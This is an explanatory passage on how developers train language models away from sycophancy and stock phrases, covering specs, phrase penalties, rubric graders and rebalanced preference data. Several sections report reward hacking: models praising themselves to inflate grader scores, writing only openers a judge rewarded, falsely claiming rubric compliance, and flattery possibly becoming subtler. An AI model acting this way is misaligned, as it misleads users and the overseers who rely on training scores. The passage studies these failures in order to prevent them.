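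Both companies combine explicit rules with judgment. OpenAI concedes that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters, and it says more autonomous systems will need broader skills, including communicating uncertainty well. Anthropic says it generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but it uses Claude's system prompt to ban individual words.

### From document to training

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out the training recipe, because recipes change more often than the intended behavior. There are three main ways to use such a text in training.

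One way is to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning that follow the guidance. People can write them, or a model can with the document in its prompt. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to generate conversations where the guidance matters, along with responses that fit it. Good examples make a stock opener less common before reinforcement learning starts, but they don't change what reinforcement learning rewards. In the idealized model from the first section, with a bonus of 0.3 and a β of 0.1, an opener went from 10% of replies to 69%. If better examples had cut the starting share to 1%, the same training would still have raised it to 17%.

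Developers can also have people or models rank candidate replies by how well they follow the document, as Anthropic does with Claude. If developers use the rankings as preference data, the guidance's effect on the reward depends on whether the grader detects flattery and how much weight its rankings carry relative to the other rewards.

The third way is to train the model to reason about the text. OpenAI introduced a method for this in 2024, called deliberative alignment, and applied it to safety policies:

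1. The developer gives a model a user's request together with the relevant policy, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers.
2. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
3. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers that remain. The model learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
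4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that has access to the policy.

A model trained this way on a rule about praise could consider, before writing a compliment, whether the user would learn anything from it. That would suit guidance given as a reason, which a model has to apply anew each time. OpenAI describes deliberative alignment as helpful but incomplete, and notes that personality, safety boundaries and expressing uncertainty often need different techniques.

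### How well models follow the Spec

Guo and Wolfe (2026) published OpenAI's first full test of adherence to its Model Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They split the text-only parts of the Spec into 225 specific points and tested them with 596 short conversations, each with a note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7. A response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

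| Model | Responses that complied with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe attribute some of the rise to changes in the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight its prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, so it may have favored its own style. The researchers checked the grading notes against human labels, which reduces that risk but doesn't rule it out.

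The test provides little evidence about flattery and filler. Guo and Wolfe discuss results for the whole Spec and for its top-level sections, but give no separate figure for sycophancy or stock phrases. Such a figure would also rest on very few prompts, because the test averages fewer than three per point. A model that flattered users in one reply out of ten would show no flattery in three replies 73% of the time. Each grading note also directs attention to one point, so a reply about taxes that opened with "Great question!" might well count as compliant. OpenAI says in its March 2026 account that it has more targeted tests of sycophancy and style, but it gives no results from them.

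### When the reward disagrees with the document

The clearest evidence that written guidance is not enough is the GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had published the line about the sponge ten weeks earlier and had released another version of the Spec on April 11.

Training may have inadvertently taught the model behavior that conflicts with the Spec, which OpenAI lists as a possible cause of such mismatches. The obvious candidate is the update's new reward based on users' clicks. Delay fits less well. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models, and ten weeks falls within that window, but a lag could only explain why the model had not yet improved, not why it got worse.

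In the same idealized model, a document can fail even when a grader enforces it. Suppose again that praise earns 0.3 from user approval and starts at 10% of replies, that β is 0.1, and that a grader using the Spec catches every instance.

| Grader's deduction for praise | Share of replies with praise after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |

The guidance is worded identically in all four rows. With a deduction of 0.1, compliments become more than four times as common, even though the grader marks every one as a violation.

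More recent models have also departed from the guidance on filler. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, promising fewer unnecessary caveats. Thirteen days later it updated the model to reduce teasers such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". It had added the commitment against unhelpful time in the app half a year earlier. The model could have learned the teasers from a reward that favored longer conversations, or by imitating text that already contained them. It is also unclear from OpenAI's note whether the update changed the model's weights. In January 2026 the company had adjusted the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt. If it handled the teasers the same way, it did not fix whatever in training taught the model to write them.

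## Penalizing listed phrases during reinforcement learning

A developer can also make a stock phrase cost something while the model is learning from rewards. If r(y) is the reward that response y would otherwise earn, the penalized reward is

r'(y) = r(y) − λ × [phrase present]

The bracket equals 1 if the response contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and λ (lambda) is the size of the deduction. Under the exponential formula from the first section, the deduction divides the odds that a response contains the phrase by exp(λ/β). If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of about 148.

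Training with the penalty changes the model's weights, but the training reward still includes the reward model's score, r(y). If the reward model gave flattery higher scores before the penalty was added, it still does.

### Detecting the phrase

The detector that needs the least compute is a text-pattern match, a short program that looks for strings such as "great question" in the first sentence. It uses almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text. However, it misses paraphrases such as "What a thoughtful thing to ask!", and if the developer lets it search the whole reply, it will flag a list of chatbot clichés that the user asked for.

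A classifier is a model, often a small one, that a developer trains on labeled examples to score flattery. The developer then subtracts λ times the score instead of a fixed amount. A classifier can recognize unlisted compliments that resemble its training examples. But nobody can read the rule it applies, so its mistakes are hard to predict.

The third option is to have a language model grade each reply against every criterion in a written rubric. The developer can change a criterion by editing a sentence, and the grader can consider context, such as whether the user asked for encouragement. This is the slowest option because the grader has to read every reply the training run produces, and a small run can produce 100,000.

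These detectors work well together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check length, format and forbidden strings, and a grading model to check anything that depends on meaning. It then averages the scores, which can make the penalty for breaking a ban very small. If the program checks make up a third of the reward and a prompt has four of them, one forbidden string lowers the total by a twelfth, or about 0.08, which wouldn't offset a bonus of 0.3.

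### Subtraction and veto

Subtracting a penalty λ for a listed phrase only works if λ is larger than the reward the phrase adds. The developer usually doesn't know how much that is, and it may vary by context. If praise adds 0.1 in answers to technical questions and 0.6 in answers to personal ones, a penalty of 0.5 removes it from the technical answers but still leaves a net gain of 0.1 for using it in the personal ones.

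A veto avoids the problem by canceling all other reward when the phrase appears. For example, a thorough answer that opens with "Great question!" might score 0.9, and an evasive answer without praise 0.3. A deduction of 0.5 leaves the thorough answer ahead, 0.4 to 0.3, but a veto reduces its score to 0, below the evasive answer. In both cases the model does best with a thorough answer that omits the opener, but with a veto this holds however much raters like praise.

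A veto makes the detector's mistakes more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags a good answer, subtraction lowers the answer's reward by 0.5, while a veto removes all of it.

A veto, which gives any reply containing a listed phrase a score of 0, can also waste training data. Many current methods generate a group of replies to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every reply in a group opens with praise, a veto scores them all 0, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Subtracting a fixed penalty lowers all the scores equally, so the model still learns which answer was best, though it learns nothing about praise. The waste matters most early in training, when such openers are common.

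A score of zero also works as a penalty only if typical replies score above zero. Zero has no special meaning in a Bradley-Terry reward model, because adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If typical replies score −2, giving zero to replies that contain a listed phrase rewards them.

### Kimi K2's rubrics

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the rubrics it used for its language model K2 in a technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 writes several responses, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs.

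Moonshot gives the critic three core criteria. One calls for an objective tone and faults "unwarranted flattery or excessive praise", along with commentary on the user's query. Another covers conversational flow and calls for follow-up questions to be used judiciously, which bears on sign-offs. Moonshot then adds two outright bans:

- A response must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!"
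- It must not contain any sentence or clause explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request.

In this scheme, the penalty for a compliment is the reduction in a response's chance of winning its comparisons, with no separate weight λ. Moonshot lets the critic weigh rubrics against its own judgment unless they are mandatory, so the penalty can differ from one pair to the next.

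The first ban is narrow and easy to apply, while the core criterion also covers compliments that come later or use other words. Moonshot lists the rubrics without measuring how often K2 praised users before or after their use, so the list shows what Moonshot wanted to suppress but not how well the rubrics worked. Moonshot admits that the rubrics may also discourage honest hedging.

### Graders and self-praise

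The second ban is more surprising, because users seldom complain that an assistant ends with "This response covers all the points you asked for." Moonshot says it wrote the bans to eliminate reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the answer. The most likely explanation is that responses containing such sentences were winning comparisons they should have lost. Moonshot's training on checkable instructions supports this explanation, since it includes a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

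Other researchers have seen models do this. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed, during training against a rubric, that its answers satisfied the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled the grader with long self-evaluations. The researchers in that work responded as Moonshot did, by adding criteria against such self-evaluations.

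A stock opener alone can earn reward from a grading model, even if no human ever liked it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader, a 72-billion-parameter model, consistently rewarded these openers even though it had a reference solution to compare them with.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of a known grader bias toward self-praise. They reversed the sign in the penalty formula, so that one grader scored each response on its merits and a second added 0.5 whenever the response contained self-praise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total and tracked the two parts separately.

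The model learned to praise itself on both datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. The total reward kept rising while the merit score fell or stalled. Training on the health questions lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues deliberately built the weakness into their grader, so their experiment can't show how common it is. It does show that a model will exploit such a weakness even when this makes its answers worse, so Moonshot's ban seems a sensible precaution. But banning the sentences that inflated the grader's scores doesn't fix the grader, and something else may inflate its scores next.

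One alternative is to change the grader. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a grader without a reference answer mostly measures how plausible a response looks. When the grader had to commit to its own answer before judging, its false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. This method suits questions with a right answer, but it is harder to apply to a poem or a piece of advice, where praise and self-praise can most easily sway the grader.

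### A defense rubric built from suspicious scores

Moonshot doesn't describe how it found its two targets. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, arrived at nearly the same two and explain how. They were training a 30-billion-parameter model with a large bank of rubrics for writing, empathy and following instructions, and in early runs the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Their response had three steps:

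1. They collected the responses from these runs whose rewards were abnormally high.
2. They sorted the exploits they found into recurring types.
3. They wrote a defense rubric against those types and applied it in all later stages of training.

The defense rubric flags gratuitous praise of the user's prompt and praise of the response itself. A flagged response gets a null score, whatever its other merits.

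The appendix prints the grading model's instructions. The grader isolates the first sentence of the response, which ends at the first period, question mark, exclamation mark or line break. It fails the response if that sentence praises or affirms the user's question with a word such as "good", "interesting" or "important". For example, "This is a great question" fails, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" passes because it praises the field.

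The grader checks the whole text for self-evaluation. This includes favorable descriptions of "this response" or "this article", and bold labels or closing notes claiming that the response is complete or well sourced. One of the examples is a note that the response follows the latest guidelines.

Such exact instructions leave little for two graders to disagree about, and they reduce the risk that a persuasive response will talk its way past the check. They also leave gaps that anyone can find by reading them:

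- "Sure! That's a great question." passes, because the first sentence ends at "Sure!"
- "You're absolutely right" passes, because it affirms the user and not the question.
- A compliment in the second paragraph passes, because the grader checks for praise only in the first sentence.

Huang and colleagues report that the defense rubric made training much more stable and allowed longer runs, because the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs became less of a problem. This is evidence that the two habits had been earning a lot of reward, but it doesn't measure how much flattery remained in other forms.

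One of the paper's examples suggests that stock language can survive a rubric aimed at it. To show that training reduced the model's "AI-like" tone, the paper includes the trained model's answer to a question about when it had felt most alive. The rubric calls for short, plain sentences and no clichés. The answer describes hiking in the Alps and includes the phrase "a testament to the fragile, glorious act of living", although "testament to" is among the best-documented marks of machine-written text. The original model had said that it doesn't have personal experiences and ended with a sign-off, "I'd love to hear your story." Training removed the sign-off but also replaced a true statement with an invented memory.

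### GPT-5's sycophancy score

OpenAI has used a broader penalty in a widely deployed product. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored each of the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, then used that score as a reward signal. OpenAI notes that system prompts, such as the one it used as a stopgap for GPT-4o that spring, have a more limited effect than further training.

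| Model | Sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5 main | 0.052 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 0.040 |

In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in GPT-5 main than in GPT-4o for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

These are large reductions, and the results from real traffic make it unlikely that the model only learned to do well on the test conversations. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides this reward, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the drop came from it. OpenAI also doesn't say what graded the responses. If the same grader, or a similar one, was used in both training and evaluation, the evaluation would miss any flattery that the grader overlooked in training.

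The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that training against visible sycophancy could make a model's flattery subtler and more dangerous, just as people who flatter too obviously annoy others and learn to hide it. It concedes that GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that a subtler version would be a large improvement in the short term. OpenAI's figures are consistent with either less flattery or more discreet flattery, although discreet flattery would have to go undetected by a grader that was looking for sycophancy in general.

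### Penalties that a model writes during training

A fixed list of penalties covers only the habits that developers noticed before training began. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a method called Dynalize that adds penalties as training goes on. Its reward is

r'(y) = r(y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits present)

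Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the responses the model in training has just written, along with their scores. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to reward and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on a model that writes a counselor's replies to patients. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% during training. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies had at least one of the habits that Dynalize had identified in its own run, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

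The method also improved the replies as a whole. On an outside benchmark of mental health support, the model trained with penalties averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 for the model trained on the reward model alone. The biggest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was in the rating for sounding natural and avoiding formulaic structure. However, the reward model's own score ended lower with penalties than without them, as one would expect if part of that score had come from the habits.

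The penalties already in force under Dynalize did not slow the spread of the opener "Okay". It spread just as it had without penalties until one that explicitly covered it was added to the list. The most common habits never disappeared completely, presumably because the reward model still rewarded them, so their penalties stayed on the list until the end of training.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model that revises the rubric a memory of earlier revisions. For each response it examines, the system reports signs of reward hacking, such as sycophancy, and whether a flaw in the rubric may have encouraged it. Before changing a criterion, it retrieves records of similar problems and of what happened after earlier fixes. Wu and colleagues found that this memory made the rubric less likely to alternate between opposite corrections. A developer could easily start such a cycle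 by banning praise, finding the model cold, and then rewarding warmth.

### How paraphrases escape

The spread of "Okay" resembles the first section's example, in which unlisted praise grew after the developer penalized "Great question!" How much praise escapes the penalty depends on how much of it the list covers. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, 8% of replies begin with a listed opener, 2% with an unlisted paraphrase, and 90% with no praise. Both kinds of praise earn a bonus of 0.3, and β is 0.1.

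| Training | Listed openers | Unlisted paraphrases | No praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| With the bonus | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| With the bonus and a penalty of 1.0 on listed openers | about 0% | 31% | 69% |
| With the bonus removed | 8% | 2% | 90% |

As before, the bonus multiplies the weight of each praising reply by about 20, so the three weights become 161, 40 and 90. Dividing each by their total gives the second row. The penalty turns the listed openers' bonus of 0.3 into a loss of 0.7, which shrinks their weight from 161 to less than 0.01. The other two weights stay at 40 and 90, so almost all replies are now of those two kinds.

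The penalty reduces total praise from 69% to 31%, but praise is still three times as common as before training, and paraphrases more than double. A developer who counted only the listed openers would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

Paraphrases of the listed openers already earned reward before the penalty, so they replace some of the listed openers when the penalty makes those less frequent. This calculation doesn't assume that the model searches for a way around the penalty.

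A bigger penalty doesn't help either. The model already almost never uses the listed openers, so raising the deduction from 1 to 10 leaves praise at 31%. The result depends on how much of the praise the list covers. To reach the 10% that removing the bonus would achieve, the list would have to cover 95% of the praise that the model produced before training, instead of 80%.

The effect of an 80% detection rate also depends on which instances the detector misses. The list in the example always misses the same ones. If a grader also caught four out of five instances of praise but missed at random, every kind of praise would receive an average penalty of 0.8, which outweighs the bonus of 0.3, and praise would fall below 0.1% of replies. So a detector can be quite unreliable and still work, provided that its misses don't follow a pattern the model can learn.

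Real training differs from the formula because a model can learn only from replies it happens to write. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a bonus for phrases that bless the user had no effect on one dataset, and the researchers suspect that the model wrote such phrases too rarely to discover the reward. A paraphrase that starts at 2% is common enough for the model to discover, since it would appear about ten times in a batch of 512 replies, the size that Baldo and colleagues used.

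Breunig takes a more favorable view of narrow rules in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, arguing that a few tightly defined rules, with no attempt to be comprehensive, leave less room for reward hacking. Such rules do stop a model from breaking them and getting away with it, because it is hard to persuade a grader that "Good question!" isn't a compliment. But the model can still avoid the rule by paraphrasing. K2's rubrics are better protected against this than the list in the example because they also include a broad criterion against flattery.

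### When a broad grader becomes the new target

A broad grader closes the gap if it recognizes praise in any form and deducts at least as much reward as the praise earns. In the example, deducting 1.0 for both kinds of praise practically eliminates praise, even when it is informative, unless the grader can tell informative praise from empty praise. The rubric therefore has to define unwarranted praise, which brings back the difficulty of enforcing a reason instead of a rule.

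During training, the model writes hundreds of thousands of replies, and the update reinforces the ones that score well, including those the grader scored highly by mistake. If the grader consistently accepts a certain kind of compliment, such as praise phrased as an observation about the user's reasoning, that kind will spread as the unlisted paraphrases did.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which training went badly wrong. A grader with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but graders without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much less concise and somewhat less accurate.

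The cause was mostly the balance of the rubric. About 90% of its weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, so the model learned to include more of everything. Some of these criteria concerned safety, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, and a boilerplate disclaimer could satisfy them, so the rubric rewarded reflexive hedging. A single added criterion against filler would have to offset all the criteria that reward adding text.

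A developer can detect the problem with a second grader that isn't used in training. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training grader and a stronger model from a different family grade the same responses, on prompts unlike those used in training. It then tracks how far the training grader overrates the model and how many criteria it marks as satisfied that the stronger grader rejects. If a model's score for avoiding flattery kept improving with the training grader but not with the second, that would be a warning. The second grader can also be wrong, and the test can't reveal a kind of flattery that both graders miss.

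Keeping the grader up to date also helps. Moonshot continued to train K2's critic during reinforcement learning, using tasks with checkable answers, so that its standards would keep up as the model changed. Baldo and colleagues leave the smaller grading model unchanged and change the list it uses. Their method can add a penalty for a habit only after the habit appears in the model's replies, so training has already begun to reinforce each new form of praise by the time the grader penalizes it.

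## Rebalancing the preference data behind the reward model

A penalty on a phrase does not change the reward model's tendency to score responses higher when they contain it. A developer can instead change what the reward model learns from the preference data.

### How an imbalance becomes a bonus

Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response begins with "Great question!", and that raters preferred that response in 600 of them. Suppose also that the two responses in each pair are otherwise equally good. The reward model can then account for the labels only by giving the opener a bonus, b. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the response with the opener wins with probability sigmoid(b), and the labels are most probable when sigmoid(b) equals the observed share, 0.6. This gives

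b = ln(600/400) = 0.405

Pairs in which both responses have the opener, or neither does, contribute nothing, because the bonus cancels out.

To remove the bonus, the developer adds reversed pairs, in which the response with the opener is labeled worse. Adding 200 of them leaves 600 pairs that favor the opener and 600 that don't, so the bonus is ln(1) = 0. The table shows the effect of adding more or fewer reversed pairs when the opener initially appears in 10% of replies and β is 0.1.

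| Reversed pairs added | Learned bonus | Share of replies with the opener after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.182 | 41% |
| 200 | 0 | 10% |
| 300 | −0.154 | 2.3% |

A β of 0.1 is realistic, since *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used that value when it trained Llama 3 by direct preference optimization. At that setting, a developer who adds only 100 pairs too few ends up with four times as many openers as intended.

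### Balancing apologies in Llama 3

Meta used a simple form of balancing on Llama 3. The model's early training data had too many emojis and exclamation points, and the tone was overly apologetic. To correct the tone, Meta identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and balanced the proportion of examples that contained them.

Models had written most of this data, which makes such phrases hard to keep out. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each time sampling new examples from its latest models. For many prompts, it generated 10 to 30 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. If the reward model always scored apologetic answers highest, an apologetic phrase that appears in 10% of answers would appear in 65% of the kept answers with 10 candidates and in 96% with 30. The next model would then learn from those answers. A weaker preference would have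 the same effect more slowly.

Balancing or filtering the examples interrupts this cycle. OpenAI later used filtering for creature words. But if the developer balances only the example answers, the reward model still scores answers with the phrase higher. Meta doesn't specify whether it also balanced the preference pairs, and it published no counts from before or after the balancing.

Another part of Meta's process could have produced reversed pairs based on human judgment. After choosing the better response, annotators could edit it, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. If an annotator deleted a needless apology, the version without the apology would rank higher.

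### When the opener goes with better answers

The calculation above assumes that the opener is unrelated to quality. Suppose instead that the opener is on the better answer in two-thirds of the pairs, perhaps because the stronger of two models uses it more. If raters ignore openers and pick the better answer 80% of the time, the response with the opener still wins 600 times in 1,000.

A reward model that could recognize better answers would attribute those wins to quality and give the opener no bonus. But a developer who only counted openers would see 600 wins and 400 losses, and add 200 pairs in which the opener loses. If each added pair compared the same answer with and without the opener, the best fit would give the opener a score of about −0.6. Training at β = 0.1 would then reduce the opener from 10% of replies to 0.03%. Few users would miss "Great question!", but the same mistake could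 remove a useful caveat that good answers tend to contain.

If the weaker model uses more openers, the count instead understates how much raters like them, and 200 reversed pairs won't be enough. To tell whether the count overstates or understates this preference, a developer has to vary the opener while keeping the rest of the answer the same.

### Testing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that both would have the side effects of rewriting.

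The sycophancy test used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The rewriting prompt suggested validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, so the test mixes sycophantic praise and agreement.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two figures for each model they tested:

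- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

The ideal miscalibration is zero. The ideal skew is whatever it is for people, since people may have good reasons to prefer a list.

All four reward models were trained on the same public set of preference pairs. On average, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated positively with a reward model's preference (+0.36) and weakly negatively with people's (−0.12).

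The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.64. When only one response contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.18.

Jargon does seem to go with better answers. Raters slightly favored it in the training data, but when Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it on its own, people rejected it about four times in five. Knowledgeable answers probably contain more technical terms, and the raters were rewarding the knowledge. The two groups of raters also saw different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

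### The repair, and why it didn't help with sycophancy

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, in four steps:

1. Label the responses in the existing preference data for the feature.
2. Select pairs in which neither response has it.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature, and keep the original label, so that the response with the feature loses.
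4. Train the reward model further on these pairs, sometimes mixed with ordinary ones.

They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature. The reward model probably learns less from each of these pairs than from one that differs only in the feature, because the losing response was already worse and the model may already rank the two correctly.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, though the benefit was uneven. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

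| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though that rise could easily be chance.

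The researchers think this happened because the reward models already preferred the sycophantic version less often than people did, so the added pairs moved them further from human judgment. For this feature, then, the reward models had not exaggerated what people liked. That doesn't make them safe to train on, because they still preferred the sycophantic version in many pairs, in line with what Shapira and colleagues found for agreement.

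The human judgments on sycophancy were also close to random. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and only about 22% of the three-person votes were unanimous, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The 22% follows from the paper's rater agreement rate of 74.1%, which counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a 2-to-1 vote as two-thirds. No reward model could reliably match the majority when the votes are this close to random.

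A developer may not want the reward model to match how often people choose flattering answers. If people choose them half the time and the developer wants no flattery, miscalibration is the wrong measure, because it counts as an error every case where the reward model rejects a flattering answer that most people preferred.

### AI judges as the source of the preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a developer used judges like these to label preference data, the sycophancy bonus from the formula above would be between 1.1 and 1.7, roughly three to four times the 0.405 in the first example.

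So the incentive to flatter may depend more on who labels the pairs than on how the reward model learns from them. The three judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but more recent work also supports this conclusion. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores responses on a list of behaviors and learns a weight for each. Gemma, a Google model, provided the labels by judging responses against Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution forbids sycophancy, but the reward model learned a positive weight for it.

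The judge's instructions can make sycophancy worse even when they sound harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) identified 20 values that could lead an AI judge to favor sycophantic responses, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model against rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed some of these values. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasized them had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that suppressed them. The effect is modest given that the researchers had picked the values for their potential to cause it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

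### What human raters reward

In the same Meta study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how strongly human raters favor agreement. They had an AI grader place each response in three public datasets on a seven-level scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The last column of the table applies the formula from the start of this section to their figures, leaving out ties.

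| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Preferred response agrees less | Implied bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users voting) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, and it is weak in any single comparison. But in the idealized model at β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.35 is enough to raise a habit from 10% of replies to 79%.

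However, the implied bonus does not account for whether the user was right, and much of the preference comes from cases where agreeing was appropriate. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable response led by about 14 percentage points in the first two datasets. When the user held an invalid view on a moral or personal matter, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment the less agreeable response led by 2.3.

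A developer who balanced agreement across a whole dataset would therefore also teach the reward model to favor responses that withhold agreement from users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting the data by category, so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correction. They also recommend collecting the data differently, since the three datasets differ so much. Voters on Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they like, while the Community Alignment annotators may have thought more about values.

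The study covers agreement, so it doesn't measure how much raters like "Great question!" But praise raises the same problem, because raters may have rewarded it mostly when the question was good, and a reward model can learn from those cases that praise is good in general.

### Reward models that separate style from substance

Augmentation requires the developer to know which feature to rewrite. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal representation of a response into two parts. Only the first part determines the score, and a limit on how much information it can hold discourages it from keeping anything unnecessary. The second part is meant to hold whatever is irrelevant to preference, such as length or stock phrasing. During training, a small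 network predicts the raters' choices from the second part, and the model adjusts to make those predictions fail.

For their test, they added the stock opener "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. On average, 64% of pairs then had the opener only on the preferred response and 4% only on the rejected one. These odds of 16 to 1 give a bonus of 2.77 under the earlier formula. On the test pairs, they added the opener to preferred and rejected responses equally often.

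| Reward model | Accuracy on the altered test pairs | Change from training on unaltered data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 |

The standard model had learned to rely on the opener, and CausalRM mostly hadn't. It isn't obvious why the method works, because the opener did predict the label in the altered data and the model had no instruction to disregard it. The limit on information probably explains much of the effect, since InfoRM has that limit without the split and lost only 4.0 points. The experiment measured the accuracy of reward models, not how often an assistant trained with CausalRM would use the opener.

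Another approach is to add pairs labeled "tie" to the preference data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them equally good, since neither is relevant. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model that favors bullet points not to reward them by themselves.

For an opener, ties would be safer than reversed pairs but less efficient. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, adding 1,000 ties to the original 600 wins and 400 losses gives 1,100 wins and 900 losses, which halves the bonus to 0.20. More ties bring it closer to zero but can never make it negative, so a developer who overestimates the problem won't penalize a harmless phrase.

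### Editing a finished reward model

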